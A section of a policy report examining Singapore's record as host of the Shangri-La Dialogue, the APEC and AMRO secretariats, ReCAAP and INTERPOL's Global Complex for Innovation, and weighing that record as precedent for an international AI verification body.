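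Austin did meet Li's successor, Dong, a year later. It was the first in-person meeting between the two countries' defence chiefs in 18 months, and Austin told the conference, "Dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity." Singapore was a convenient place to meet, but Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed to resume military talks at their summit in California in November 2023, and Austin and Dong had spoken by video the following April.

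The day before the 2025 conference opened, the Chinese defence ministry announced that it would send a delegation from its National Defense University. Bloomberg's *China Defense Minister Skips Singapore Forum Attended by Hegseth* (2025) pointed out that Defence Minister Dong Jun's absence ruled out what could have been his first meeting with US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth described China in his speech as a threat to the region, and Beijing accused the United States of vilifying China.

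### The 2026 session

The latest session ran from 29 to 31 May 2026, with 44 countries due to attend. Dong stayed away again. The printed agenda still listed a Sunday plenary called "China's Cooperative Partnerships in the Asia-Pacific", but the organisers cancelled it at the last moment and renumbered the later sessions, according to an attendee's report, the Canon Institute for Global Studies' *IISS SHANGRI-LA DIALOGUE 23rd Asia Security Summit, Singapore* (2026).

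Chinese delegates sat on two of the three special-session panels and asked questions throughout the weekend. One pressed Japan's defence minister about Japanese war crimes in the Second World War. Mothership's *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026) reports that Chan objected when journalists called the delegation "low-level". But Zhou Bo, a retired colonel in the delegation, said its level was relatively low this time.

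Bad relations with Washington can't easily explain Dong's absence. Hegseth said in his speech that relations were better than they had been in many years, and he had met Dong in Beijing earlier in May, during a visit by Trump (Malay Mail (2026)). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, thinks Beijing wanted to avoid tough questions, which could have included many about the military purges. The two previous defence ministers, Wei and Li, have both received suspended death sentences, according to Southeast Asia Post's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), and analysts wonder how far the purges have damaged China's armed forces. Diplomats added that Beijing may have feared another hostile speech from Hegseth, though the one he gave was fairly restrained.

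Asia Media Centre (2026), a New Zealand site, calls China's level of participation a barometer of its relationship with the West. The record since 2019 fits this only loosely. China sent its defence minister in 2023, when relations were bad enough for him to refuse a meeting, but not in 2026, when they had improved. Attendance also depends on Chinese domestic politics and on what Beijing expects to hear. Talks between the two defence chiefs, including those held in other cities, seem to be a better sign of relations than whether both attend.

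Australia, Singapore and more than a dozen other countries used the conference to launch voluntary principles for cooperating to protect undersea cables and similar infrastructure. Australia, Britain and the United States also announced a joint project on unmanned undersea vehicles. Hegseth nevertheless told delegates that the region needed "more ships, more subs" and "less Shangri-La".

### Talk about military AI

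The conference held its first special session on AI and cyberwarfare in 2018, according to Shephard Media's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*, and AI was on the programme again in 2024. By 2026, AI came up in nearly every session, though not in Hegseth's.

The longest discussion was on a panel about strategic stability, a subject that usually means nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket forces, argued that AI shortens decision time so much that people can no longer judge the situation and will act irrationally and in extreme ways. He could draw on recent experience, since Pakistan and India had fought in 2025. The Dutch chief of defence, Onno Eichelsheim, agreed that AI creates a huge risk of escalation, but said armed forces were already using it and would keep doing so. Meng said the United States and Israel had used AI to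 select more than a thousand targets in the first days of their war with Iran.

Meng also complained that the United States and Russia now had no nuclear treaties, no verification and no dialogue. He proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Like Xi's 2015 assurance about missiles, such a promise would be very hard to check.

The session produced no agreement on military AI, as The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat at Asia’s premier defense* notes. The conference has no procedure for adopting one, because a private institute runs it and delegates do not vote on texts. Governments can still use the weekend to launch something they have prepared among themselves, as they did with the undersea principles, but they had nothing ready on military AI. The formal discussion moved two weeks later to Geneva, where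 the UN convened exchanges under a General Assembly resolution supported by 167 countries (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A government that wants rules with wide legal standing has good reason to prefer the UN, even if the conversation in Singapore is livelier.

### Complaints about the organiser

Beijing has long suspected that the Dialogue serves Western interests. The Strategist's 2019 article traces this suspicion to the oddity of a London think tank running an Asian defence summit, and says it grew after 2004, when Donald Rumsfeld began the custom of US defence secretaries attending. Benjamin Ho, who coordinates the China programme at RSIS, writes that China has always seen the event as somewhat designed to promote Western views. Bilahari Kausikan, a retired Singaporean diplomat, comes close to conceding the point when he says the Dialogue was always primarily about anchoring the United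 States in Southeast Asia, and that a Chinese minister would be "nice but not essential".

The IISS replies that it owes no allegiance to any government and that "it alone decides what activities to conduct", and it describes the Dialogue as open to participants whatever their geopolitical position. The programme offers some evidence for this, since it has given China's minister equal billing with America's and lets Chinese officers question anyone. Bisley and Taylor, in *China's engagement with regional security multilateralism*, find that China has acted there at different times as a blocker, a socialised participant, a shaper of the forum and an opportunist. This level of involvement suggests that China does not consider the conference hopelessly biased.

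The sponsorship is harder to defend. Arms manufacturers sponsor a conference where their customers discuss what to buy, and the 2026 programme included an invitation-only lunch for sponsors. None of the corporate sponsors that the IISS named for 2024 was a mainland Chinese company. Palantir sponsored the conference in 2024 and 2025, and Helsing, a German company that makes military AI, did so in 2026. The institute says that it draws its income from many sources to avoid depending on any one of them, and that its trustees oversee who may donate. These safeguards are reasonable for a debate, but they would not be enough for a body that judged whether AI companies or their governments were keeping an agreement, because the losing side would cite the sponsors as evidence of bias.

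China's alternative is the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference it holds in Beijing each autumn, where it sets the agenda and answers Western criticism on its own terms. The United States usually sends fairly junior officials. In 2024 a deputy assistant secretary of defence led its delegation, though Singapore's defence minister attended. Each power therefore has a conference where it is more comfortable, and can send a professor or a mid-level official to the other one. Singapore's Dialogue still has the better record of bringing the American and Chinese defence chiefs together.

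### What the series adds to the record

Unlike the two summits, the Dialogue also shows what happens when governments don't want to meet. Its dates are known months ahead, so a refusal or an absence is visible. The US and Chinese defence chiefs both attended in four of the six years and held talks in three of them. China's stayed away in the other two. The hotel, the organiser and the host's hospitality hardly changed over this period, but the two governments' willingness to talk did. In May 2026 they were willing, but met in Beijing instead. A good venue is useful because it makes a meeting easier to arrange, but it cannot persuade unwilling governments to hold one.

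The series is also good evidence that Singapore can sustain a forum over time. The city has hosted 23 sessions under three prime ministers and has kept admitting both sides' officers, even in years when relations between them were very bad. This supports using Singapore for regular AI talks between officials or technical experts, perhaps in a smaller and more private format. Ho suggests that smaller forums would suit sensitive topics better.

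The Dialogue could continue when China sent lower-ranking delegations because it does not depend on China's attendance. The other ministers still gave speeches, held bilateral meetings and found the trip useful. Inspectors checking an agreement between the United States and China could not do their work if either country sent a professor instead of an official and declined to answer questions.

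## Permanent secretariats: APEC and two smaller bodies

Singapore also hosts several international bodies whose staff live and work there all year. Joining one is a bigger commitment than attending a summit or a weekend conference, because a government that quarrels with a rival, or with Singapore, has to decide whether to leave its people in place. The best known is the secretariat of APEC, the forum where Ma had hoped to meet Xi. Two smaller bodies do work closer to monitoring. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) reviews the economies of the Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea, and the ReCAAP Information Sharing Centre collects reports of piracy.

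### The APEC Secretariat

APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue with no permanent staff. By 1992 its members were running joint projects on subjects including energy statistics and toxic algae. Their ministers met in Bangkok that September and created a secretariat and a common fund. APEC's *Fourth Ministerial Meeting Joint Statement* (1992) records their agreement that the secretariat would be based in Singapore, but does not give their reasons. The office opened on 5 February 1993, less than three months before the Wang–Koo talks.

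China, Hong Kong and Taiwan had joined APEC the year before the Bangkok meeting. APEC decides by consensus, so China, Taiwan and the United States could each have blocked the choice of Singapore, but none did. Russia accepted the existing seat when it joined in 1998.

These governments can belong to one forum because APEC does not call its members states. APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes them as "member economies" that deal with one another on trade and economic matters. Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei" and Hong Kong as "Hong Kong, China". This lets Beijing's officials work with Taipei's without recognising a second government, much as the titles "Mr Xi" and "Mr Ma" did for the two leaders in 2015. Even under this formula, Taiwan's president has never attended an APEC leaders' meeting, and Taipei sends an envoy instead.

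A similar formula might be useful for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and an agreement that involved counting chips could require its help. But APEC's members take on no treaty obligations, so they have never had to settle whether an international inspector could enter a Taiwanese factory or which government would give permission.

The secretariat has limited powers. The Bangkok Declaration (APEC, 1992) made it a "support mechanism" that coordinates activities, provides logistical and technical services and manages the money. It reports to a committee of members' senior officials, and can act on the members' behalf only when ministers direct it to through that committee. Ministers approve its budget every year, and an outside auditor checks its accounts. According to APEC, it now helps oversee more than 250 projects. It also has a unit that publishes economic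 analysis, but it has no authority to demand information from a member or to declare that a member has broken a promise.

Singapore paid for the APEC secretariat's building, which stands on the grounds of the National University of Singapore. In the early 2010s the secretariat had about 60 staff, of whom about 17 were diplomats on loan from member economies. Members' regular contributions then totaled about US$3.38 million a year. Singapore spent about three and a half times that annual amount on hosting Trump and Kim. The secretariat now has over 70 staff from the 21 member economies, according to APEC's *Careers* page.

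Until 2009, the economy hosting APEC's meetings each year also supplied the secretariat's executive director, so an American ran the office in 1993 and a Chinese diplomat in 2001. Since 2010 the director has served a fixed three-year term, and candidates from any member economy can apply. An AI verification body would need at least this much continuity, since a chief inspector who was replaced every year would have little time to follow up a suspicion. It would also be awkward if the inspected powers took turns supplying the chief inspector.

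### Singapore's immunities statute

The Bangkok Declaration gave the secretariat legal capacity, such as the power to sign contracts, but did not mention immunities. Protection from Singapore's police and courts has to come from Singapore's own law. The main statute, which dates from British rule, is the *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act 1948*, published by Singapore Statutes Online.

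The Act lists possible immunities, and an organisation receives some or all of them only if Singapore's President grants them by order. Two organisations in Singapore can therefore have different protection, and the APEC Secretariat's immunities depend on the terms Singapore has set for it, not on the Bangkok Declaration.

The list is fairly generous and broadly matches what Austria offers the IAEA. An organisation's offices and archives can be as inviolable as an embassy's. The organisation can be immune from lawsuits and exempt from most taxes. It can also import and export goods for official use despite Singapore's trade restrictions, which would help a laboratory that needed to bring in servers and later send them away. Members' representatives, senior officers and people on missions can have the legal immunity of diplomats. Ordinary staff can be immune for their official acts and exempt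 from income tax on their salaries.

A verification body might still not qualify for immunity by the ordinary route, which is open only to organisations that Singapore belongs to. A commission of only the United States and China would not qualify, and Singapore might not want to join it, since membership would give it a stake in the commission's disputes. Since 2016, a minister has also been able to make an organisation eligible by adding it to a short schedule of named bodies through a notice in the government gazette. The schedule now contains an international court for the law of the sea, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The BIS notice took effect on 16 January 2020, and Singapore published the BIS's immunities order the same day. Singapore could probably accommodate a two-country commission just as quickly, without joining it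 or passing a new act of parliament.

The Act also bars an order from giving any person more immunity than an international agreement requires. Negotiators of a host-country agreement would therefore have to ask for every immunity their staff might need, because the President could not later add any that the agreement did not require.

Another condition is that the government must publish the names of any representatives, senior officers or people on missions to whom the President grants diplomatic-style immunity. Although this is harmless for an APEC official who manages fisheries projects, it might be harmful for an inspector who knows how a government hides its data centres, because a foreign intelligence service would like to identify that person.

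The most worrying provision is section 5, on reciprocity. Singapore may refuse or withdraw immunities from the nationals or representatives of any country that fails to give corresponding treatment to Singapore's own. States often use reciprocity to protect their diplomats, which is reasonable between two foreign ministries, but in a verification body it would expose inspectors to disputes between governments. If the United States mistreated a Singaporean official, the Act would allow Singapore to withdraw American inspectors' immunity, even though they work for the organisation and not for the US government. Austria's promises to the IAEA on entry and residence, by contrast, apply regardless of Austria's relations with the country concerned. Singapore could promise in a host-country agreement never to use section 5 against the body's staff. It would be safer to put that promise into Singaporean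 law as well.

### AMRO, which reviews its members' economies

AMRO opened in Singapore in 2011. It supports the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation, a US$240 billion arrangement through which its members can borrow foreign currency from one another in a financial crisis. Lenders want to know whether a borrower can repay, so AMRO's economists visit the members, examine their finances and write assessments. Members' contributions fund the office.

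China and Japan are rivals, and each wanted influence over AMRO's work. They pledged equal shares of the lending arrangement, 32% each if Hong Kong's part counts as China's. They also split the first director's term between a Chinese and a Japanese official, and the post has alternated between the two countries since. Singapore presumably suited them as a seat because it belonged to neither, but sharing the funding and the director's post probably did more to keep both satisfied. The United States is not a member, so AMRO's record gives no direct evidence about whether Washington and Beijing would accept a joint monitoring body in Singapore.

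AMRO's reviews resemble verification in that outsiders examine a government's figures and may reach conclusions it dislikes. But AMRO depends on the member's cooperation, and the government can ignore its advice. AMRO's strongest power is to monitor whether a member that has borrowed is keeping the conditions of its loan, which would be real verification. No member had borrowed through the arrangement by 2025, so AMRO had never had to tell the lenders that a borrower was breaking those conditions.

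AMRO's legal position illustrates how Singapore treats a body that handles sensitive information. Two orders came into force when the office became a full international organisation in February 2016. The *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office) Order 2016* uses the 1948 Act. The *Diplomatic and Consular Relations (ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office) Order 2016* uses a different statute to add further protections. The 1948 list has only one item on communications, a discount on press telegrams, and the additions were presumably necessary because the list is so old.

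Under the second order, all documents AMRO owns or holds are inviolable, and the director has most of a diplomat's privileges. The test for waiving a staff member's immunity is the same as the IAEA's.

Other terms are weaker than a verification body would want. AMRO's official communications are free from "censorship", subject to any security precautions that AMRO and the government agree on. Austria promised the IAEA and the CTBTO freedom from interception, which seems broader, since someone can read a message without censoring it. The official papers of outside experts on AMRO's missions are inviolable only if the experts are on a list that AMRO and Singapore have agreed on in advance. If the same rule applied to AI inspectors, Singapore would have some say over whose papers were protected.

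Singaporean citizens and permanent residents who work for AMRO get almost none of the second order's personal protections. The exception is the chief economist, whose official papers are protected whatever his or her nationality. Many host countries are similarly unwilling to exempt their own people from their laws. But an AI laboratory in Singapore would probably hire local engineers, and it would have to decide which secrets they could take out of the building.

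Singapore can offer more than this when an international body asks for it. The *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (Bank for International Settlements) Order 2020*, in the Government Gazette, protects the bank's property in any format, including digital, from search and seizure. Inspectors who kept records of training runs would want the same clause and could cite the order as a precedent.

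### ReCAAP, which collects reports of piracy

The Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships in Asia (ReCAAP) came into force in September 2006, and its Information Sharing Centre opened in Singapore that November. The centre was the first body in the region through which governments worked together against piracy. Fourteen countries, including China, Japan and India, belonged to it by 2008, according to *Combating Piracy And Armed Robbery In Asia* (2008), an RSIS commentary by the naval officer Joshua Ho.

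Each member names one agency, such as its coast guard or navy, as its "focal point". This agency deals with incidents in the country's waters and reports them to the centre over a secure network. The centre shares the information with the other members and runs exercises and training. Its staff are local employees and officials on loan from member countries, and a council with one representative from each member oversees it. The members' contributions are voluntary.

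Ho saw a weakness in this arrangement. The centre had no operational role and learned of an attack only when a government reported it, so its own reports came late. He suggested that ships report directly to the centre, which could then alert whichever country had patrol boats nearby. Reports from ships would also have made it harder for a government to leave out an embarrassing attack. An AI agreement that relied on governments to report their own data centres would have the same weakness, and a government hiding a data centre has a much stronger motive for silence than one embarrassed by a pirate attack.

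Indonesia and Malaysia did not ratify the agreement, which was a serious gap because the region's main sea lanes run partly or wholly through their waters, where many of the attacks took place. The choice of Singapore, a small neighbour that competes with both of them for shipping, may have put them off. If so, ReCAAP would be the clearest example of a body failing to attract members it badly needed because it was based in Singapore.

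The evidence for this is thin. Ho treats the two countries' absence as a limitation but does not attribute it to the location, and adds that both governments expressed support for ReCAAP at a 2005 meeting with Singapore's foreign minister. His silence isn't conclusive, since an officer writing for a Singaporean institute might not dwell on neighbours' resentment of Singapore. But there are other plausible explanations. Both countries guard their sovereignty over the straits closely, and Malaysia's capital already had a piracy reporting centre, run by the shipping industry. The location may have contributed, but this is too uncertain to count against Singapore.

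ReCAAP partly made up for the gap by building links with the two countries' maritime agencies. This is possible when a non-member does not object to sharing some information. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI agreement, informal contact with its officials would be a very poor substitute for inspection.

The United States joined ReCAAP in 2014, so for a time both great powers were members. In January 2026 the Trump administration listed ReCAAP among 66 international bodies it meant to leave. The bodies dealt with subjects as varied as cotton and climate science, so the decision probably reflected a change in US policy rather than Singapore's conduct as host.

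### The value of three decades as evidence

The APEC Secretariat has been in Singapore for nearly 34 years, a much stronger record of durability than any series of meetings. In that time China has fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan, the United States and China have fought a trade war, and Russia has invaded Ukraine. In 2018 APEC's leaders failed for the first time to agree on a joint declaration, mainly because of a dispute between the United States and China, but the secretariat kept working. Any member could have withdrawn its officials or demanded a new seat, but the office is still in Singapore, with staff from all 21 member economies.

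However, none of them had much reason to leave. Membership requires little of them, APEC's commitments are voluntary, and the secretariat can't embarrass anyone by announcing a violation. A government angry with a rival gains nothing by pulling its officials out of an office that manages trade projects, but it might gain a lot by obstructing inspectors who were about to find an undeclared training run. APEC's long history shows that Singapore does not drive members away, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stay if membership hurt their interests.

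Singapore has also made legal orders for INTERPOL's centre, the only resident body with laboratories, and for AMRO and the BIS. In 2025 it made the *Diplomatic and Consular Relations (IEA Regional Cooperation Centre) Order 2025* for an office of the International Energy Agency. Its officials therefore know how to draft such arrangements and can adapt them to an unusual organisation.

Singapore has not always been prompt in putting legal immunities in place. It signed an agreement with the United Nations Development Programme in September 2012 but did not issue the *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (United Nations Development Programme) Order 2020* until eight years later, when it backdated the order to the day of signing. Backdating may be good enough for a development office, but inspectors with secret files would want their protection in force before they began work.

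Orders also have to hold when Singapore's interests conflict with those of the body it hosts, and the work of these bodies has rarely caused such a conflict. Singapore is itself a member of APEC, AMRO and ReCAAP, and its views on trade, regional lending and piracy mostly match their purposes. Its police have little reason to want APEC's files on customs procedures. They might have a strong reason to want a verification body's files if these contained evidence that a company in Singapore had helped to smuggle chips. Inviolability would then prevent Singapore from seizing evidence of a crime on its own territory.

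The three bodies have had only limited practice at keeping secrets. APEC publishes much of its work, and ReCAAP aims to alert shipowners to attacks. AMRO is the best precedent, since a government's private account of its banks could start a panic if it leaked. But a leaked assessment soon goes out of date, whereas a stolen copy of a frontier model's weights would still work, and the thief could run it without the owner's knowledge.

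## The INTERPOL Global Complex for Innovation

INTERPOL's centre in Singapore is the closest local precedent for an AI verification laboratory. The centre has technical staff from dozens of countries, a forensics laboratory, and police data that its members would not want published. INTERPOL, the International Criminal Police Organization, helps the police of 196 countries exchange information about crimes and suspects. Police in each member country run a national bureau that deals with INTERPOL, and INTERPOL's own officers cannot arrest anyone. INTERPOL has its headquarters in Lyon, France, and opened the Singapore centre in April 2015 as the INTERPOL Global Complex for Innovation.

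### How Singapore won the centre

INTERPOL came to Singapore because it was short of room and money in France. It began working round the clock after the attacks of 11 September 2001, took on more staff, and from 2003 had to rent expensive offices next to its headquarters. An appeal for funds to extend the building failed, and police budgets were too tight for INTERPOL to ask its members for higher dues. It then consulted several countries, and Singapore offered to pay for a new building. Herko (2023) gives this account, partly from memory, in *The INTERPOL Global Complex for Innovation in Singapore*, published in *Belügyi Szemle*, the journal of Hungary's interior ministry. He is an Austrian interior ministry official who served on the centre's planning group and worked there from 2014 to 2017.

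Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for law and home affairs, described the start a little differently. In *Speech by Kasiviswanathan Shanmugam*, he told INTERPOL's members in November 2010 that his government had accepted an invitation from the General Secretariat, INTERPOL's permanent staff. Both accounts can be true if Singapore made its offer during the consultations and a formal invitation followed.

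INTERPOL's president at the time was a Singaporean, Khoo Boon Hui, who had previously led Singapore's police. He headed the Executive Committee, which unanimously supported the plan. INTERPOL (2010) announced this support that June and quoted Khoo calling the plan "a win-win situation for INTERPOL, Singapore and Asia". His position probably helped, if only because he knew both sides well. But the plan also had to pass the General Assembly, where every member has one vote.

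The Assembly met in Doha from 8 to 11 November 2010 and endorsed the centre unanimously (INTERPOL, 2010). Shanmugam and INTERPOL's secretary general, Ronald Noble, signed the headquarters agreement on 9 November. In the resolution (INTERPOL, 2010), the delegates stated that Lyon would remain the permanent seat and wrote four times that the centre must not increase members' compulsory dues. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of trust in Singapore because the members were getting a free building and taking on no new duties, so they had little reason to object.

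According to *Singapore to house INTERPOL Global Complex* (2010), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, Noble gave Asia's economic growth and the crime likely to come with it as reasons for choosing Singapore. He also described the city as a trusted hub with many multinational companies, a strong research culture and skilled people. He did not cite neutrality between rival powers. INTERPOL's members evidently do not require a neutral host, since China and Russia both belong to the organisation even though its headquarters is in France, a NATO member.

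### Who pays

Singapore agreed to supply the land, construction and equipment, and promised to charge INTERPOL no rent for the life of the building, according to AFP's *Interpol approves new hi-tech crime centre in Singapore* (2010). Qatar also pledged US$2 million. Neither INTERPOL nor Singapore gave a construction cost when they announced the plan in 2010 or when Singapore handed over the building in 2014.

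Singapore's initial budget was too small for what INTERPOL wanted. Herko recalls that INTERPOL added its own money and gave up some of its requirements, and that private companies paid for part of the computer infrastructure through partnerships. A verification body could not safely accept such partnerships, because a company that supplies a network may be able to see what passes through it.

INTERPOL's *Financial Report and Financial Statements 2024* puts the market rent of its Singapore building at €12.0 million for the year. That is slightly more than Singapore spent on the Trump–Kim summit, and it recurs every year, although Singapore forgoes the rent rather than paying out cash. Singapore's compulsory dues were €0.47 million. Including the dues, the building and the officers it lends, Singapore provided about €13.6 million in support for INTERPOL's regular budget, more than any country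 except the United States and China.

Singapore's support for the complex is good evidence that it will back an international technical body for years without much publicity in return. That support also gives Singapore unusual weight in INTERPOL's finances. INTERPOL would lose the use of the building if it left Singapore, and a replacement elsewhere would be expensive. A police organisation can accept that dependence, but AI inspectors who might have to investigate a company in Singapore would want their funding and premises secured in advance, so that nobody could suspect them of favouring their host.

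INTERPOL's staff includes employees it pays itself and "seconded" officers, whom member governments lend to it and usually keep paying. At the end of 2024 it had 283 seconded officers across all its offices, including 12 each from the United States and China, nine from Singapore, and one each from Iran and Israel.

The centre has also lost an outside donor. In 2011 FIFA, which governs world football, agreed to give INTERPOL €20 million over ten years for a programme against match-fixing, and the centre set aside almost a whole floor for it. INTERPOL suspended the agreement in June 2015 because of the corruption investigations into FIFA, and later returned €2.9 million it had not spent. Several staff lost their jobs two months after the centre's official opening. INTERPOL then adopted stricter rules for checking partners, especially those offering money.

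### The work, and one operation from start to finish

The centre had more than 110 officers from over 50 countries when it officially opened on 13 April 2015. According to Teo's *The Interpol Global Complex for Innovation (IGCI) Inauguration Ceremony* (2015), 33 governments had seconded 45 of them. They worked mainly on digital crime. The Cyber Fusion Centre collects information about online attacks and coordinates the police response. A research unit studies new threats. A digital forensics laboratory recovers evidence from computers and phones and helps countries set up their own laboratories.

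INTERPOL already had operations rooms in Lyon and Buenos Aires, and adding a third in Singapore let it answer urgent requests at any hour while each room worked only a day shift. The rooms also support police at large events such as the 2022 World Cup. Training is another large part of the centre's work, with courses on subjects such as malware and cryptocurrencies. INTERPOL launched a Law Enforcement Academy there, according to an INTERPOL annual report summarised by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis.

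Much of the centre's information comes from companies, because security firms see far more malicious software than most police forces. AFP's *New Interpol complex in Singapore to boost fight against cyber crime* (2014) reported that a Singaporean minister made this point at the handover of the building. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, has been an INTERPOL partner from the beginning.

Operation Secure, in early 2025, is an example of how this works. It targeted software that steals passwords and card details from infected computers and sends them to servers controlled by criminals. The security companies Kaspersky, Group-IB and Trend Micro gave INTERPOL intelligence about the servers. INTERPOL's cybercrime staff turned this into reports for police forces across Asia and the South Pacific, which investigated the suspicious internet addresses in their own countries. The police and their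 partners took down 79% of these addresses and seized 41 servers holding over 100 gigabytes of data. They also arrested 32 people, 18 of them in Vietnam, and warned more than 216,000 victims and potential victims to take steps such as changing their passwords. Most of these results come from Ngiam (2025), *Interpol Global Complex for Innovation’s (IGCI) 10th Anniversary Event*, a speech by a senior official in Singapore's home affairs ministry.

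INTERPOL used Kaspersky's data even though the United States had banned sales of the company's software in 2024 over its links to Russia. It could do so because police who receive a tip about a server can examine the server themselves instead of relying on Kaspersky. Evidence about a hidden data centre would be harder to check. A government would probably dismiss an accusation based on data from a rival country's company, and the inspectors could not settle the dispute without visiting the site.

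### The original plan and the centre today

Herko describes INTERPOL's original vision for the centre as a second headquarters, a leading research facility for the world's police, and an Asian hub for police cooperation. He thinks the centre has made considerable progress but the vision as a whole is still unfulfilled.

The staff numbers support him. In 2010 Singapore's government expected the centre to eventually have about 300 staff. Herko counted around 125 in 2023, and INTERPOL (2025) reported more than 140 at the tenth anniversary, still less than half the number Singapore had expected. In 2019 INTERPOL also abolished the centre's separate directorate and divided its units between Singapore and Lyon under a new directorate for technology and innovation.

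Herko names agreement, funding and commitment as the missing conditions. By agreement he means properly settling the headquarters agreement. INTERPOL and Singapore had agreed on the text quickly but then found that they understood its legal effects differently. Some articles, which Herko doesn't identify, could not take effect as INTERPOL wanted unless Singapore changed its law, which was difficult. A few issues were never resolved. He attributes the trouble partly to inexperience, saying INTERPOL was the first intergovernmental organisation to have a headquarters agreement with Singapore. That is a little surprising, since APEC's secretariat and ReCAAP's centre were already there, but their arrangements may have been simpler.

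The centre had legal protection despite these disputes. The *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (ICPO-INTERPOL) Order 2012*, which bars Singaporean officials from entering the premises without INTERPOL's consent, took effect before construction began. INTERPOL has since sought a broader solution, and in 2025 its General Assembly adopted a general agreement on the organisation's immunities and asked all members to consider ratifying it, according to Red Notice Monitor's *At 2025 General Assembly INTERPOL releases four approved resolutions*.

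Singapore could not by itself have supplied the commitment that Herko finds missing, which is a clear decision by INTERPOL to make Asia its second centre of gravity next to Europe. INTERPOL has since invested heavily in Lyon instead. INTERPOL (2026) announced in February that French authorities would provide €61.2 million to enlarge the headquarters there, which will hold up to 1,500 officials by 2031. France is now paying for the kind of extension that INTERPOL could not afford when it turned to Singapore. Nearly three quarters of the organisation's spending is already in France.

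Statements at the centre's tenth anniversary in June 2025 were much more positive. INTERPOL described the centre as its hub for advanced technology, cybercrime partnerships and training. It recalled Operation Simda in 2015, when information from private companies helped the centre dismantle a network of infected computers in more than 190 countries. It also mentioned a toolkit that helps police use AI responsibly. Ngiam called the centre "a critical force" against international crime and thanked its staff for their work on scams, which had cost people in Singapore about S$1.1 billion in 2024.

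Both assessments can be right, because the anniversary speakers pointed to successful operations, while Herko compared the centre with the original plan, which neither INTERPOL nor Ngiam mentioned. Herko's criticism deserves some weight because he helped to build the centre and is plainly fond of it. But his account of the legal disputes is hard to check, and he left in 2017. Singapore seems to have hosted a useful technical branch of an organisation whose members never really wanted a second headquarters.

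### The rule against political cases

Nearly every country can belong to INTERPOL partly because it stays out of their political quarrels. Its constitution bars it from any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. The Heritage Foundation (2022), an American think tank, explains that the ban covers all of INTERPOL's communications, including Red Notices, its requests to police worldwide to find and hold a wanted person. These communications may concern only ordinary crimes such as murder or robbery.

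Some governments have broken the rule by requesting Red Notices against dissidents and business rivals while presenting them as common criminals. The Heritage Foundation counts this as abuse of INTERPOL. The organisation reviews requests and can reject them, but it depends heavily on what the requesting government tells it about the case.

The rule lets Russia and Ukraine report stolen passports without accepting each other's view of the war. Both have remained members during the war, and Russia paid its 2024 dues in full.

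An accusation that a government had secretly trained a military AI model would be both political and military, and INTERPOL's rules bar it from handling such matters. Singapore therefore could not simply add AI verification to the existing centre's duties. The centre could help if ordinary criminals stole a model's weights to sell them, but if the suspected thieves worked for a foreign intelligence service, the same rules would soon restrict INTERPOL's involvement.

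### Why verification is a different job

Like ReCAAP, INTERPOL relies on what its members choose to report. This works for most crime because the police forces involved want the same criminal caught. If one of them withholds some information, the others can still use what has been shared.

Suppose instead that a country has promised to declare all its large AI data centres but has left one out. A verification body that worked like INTERPOL would begin with a report from that country's national bureau, and the report would omit the site. The body's analysts could compare the report with what other members had sent, but any records those members had of the site would probably be secret intelligence, which they might refuse to share. If a company passed on a tip, the analysts would send it to the national bureau to investigate. The bureau's officials would work for the government that had hidden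 the site. They could reply that they had found nothing, and the verification body would have no right to inspect the site itself.

At each stage, a verification body would need evidence it could get without that government's consent, through chipmakers' sales records, satellite images or visits the government could not refuse. It would then need a procedure for judging the evidence and hearing the accused government's reply. INTERPOL's centre has never had these powers over its members, and its work does not require them.

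AI verification would also need more complete results than police work does. Operation Secure took down 79% of the suspicious addresses, which was a success for a police operation because every server removed protects somebody. An inspectorate that could account for only 79% of a country's advanced chips would know little about whether the country was complying, since the missing 21% might be enough for a forbidden training run.

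### What an AI body could reuse

Singapore has shown that it can give an international body a purpose-built technical building with laboratories and secure rooms, and house it there rent-free for more than a decade. The location of an AI verification body would need more thought. INTERPOL's building is opposite the US embassy, which hardly matters for police work on fraud. But embassies are common bases for electronic eavesdropping, and Chinese officials would surely object to keeping their AI secrets across the road from the American one.

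Specialists from about 45 countries work at the centre, so Singapore can evidently admit and accommodate a varied technical workforce. But seconded officers expect to return to their own governments, which can reward or punish them. In 2018 China detained INTERPOL's president, Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister, on a trip home from France, and he later went to prison for bribery. A host country cannot protect an official in that position. Inspectors from the United States or China would face a similar risk if they reported against their own government, so a verification body would do better to employ its core staff directly, on long contracts.

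Forensic methods should transfer well to AI verification. Police laboratories record who has handled each piece of evidence, so that a court can trust that nobody has altered it, and inspectors would need to do the same with chips and computer logs. INTERPOL's experience with sharing data is less relevant. A police force sends information to INTERPOL because it wants other police to use it, so the centre's main skill is getting sensitive material quickly to the right people in many countries. But inspectors would mostly have to draw conclusions about American data without letting Chinese officials see it, or the other way round.

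The legal disputes show the risk of leaving terms unsettled until late in a project. Herko advises agreeing on every detail, including the money, while the project is still an idea. INTERPOL could open the complex with some questions unsettled because no member was trying to exploit them, but a government facing an inspection would have good reason to look for such gaps.

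## Meetings on AI safety in Singapore, and where the United States and China have held their AI talks

Singapore hosted international conferences on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, and American and Chinese researchers took part in both. The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI with each other in at least six cities since May 2024, but none of the talks they announced took place in Singapore.

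### The 2025 conference

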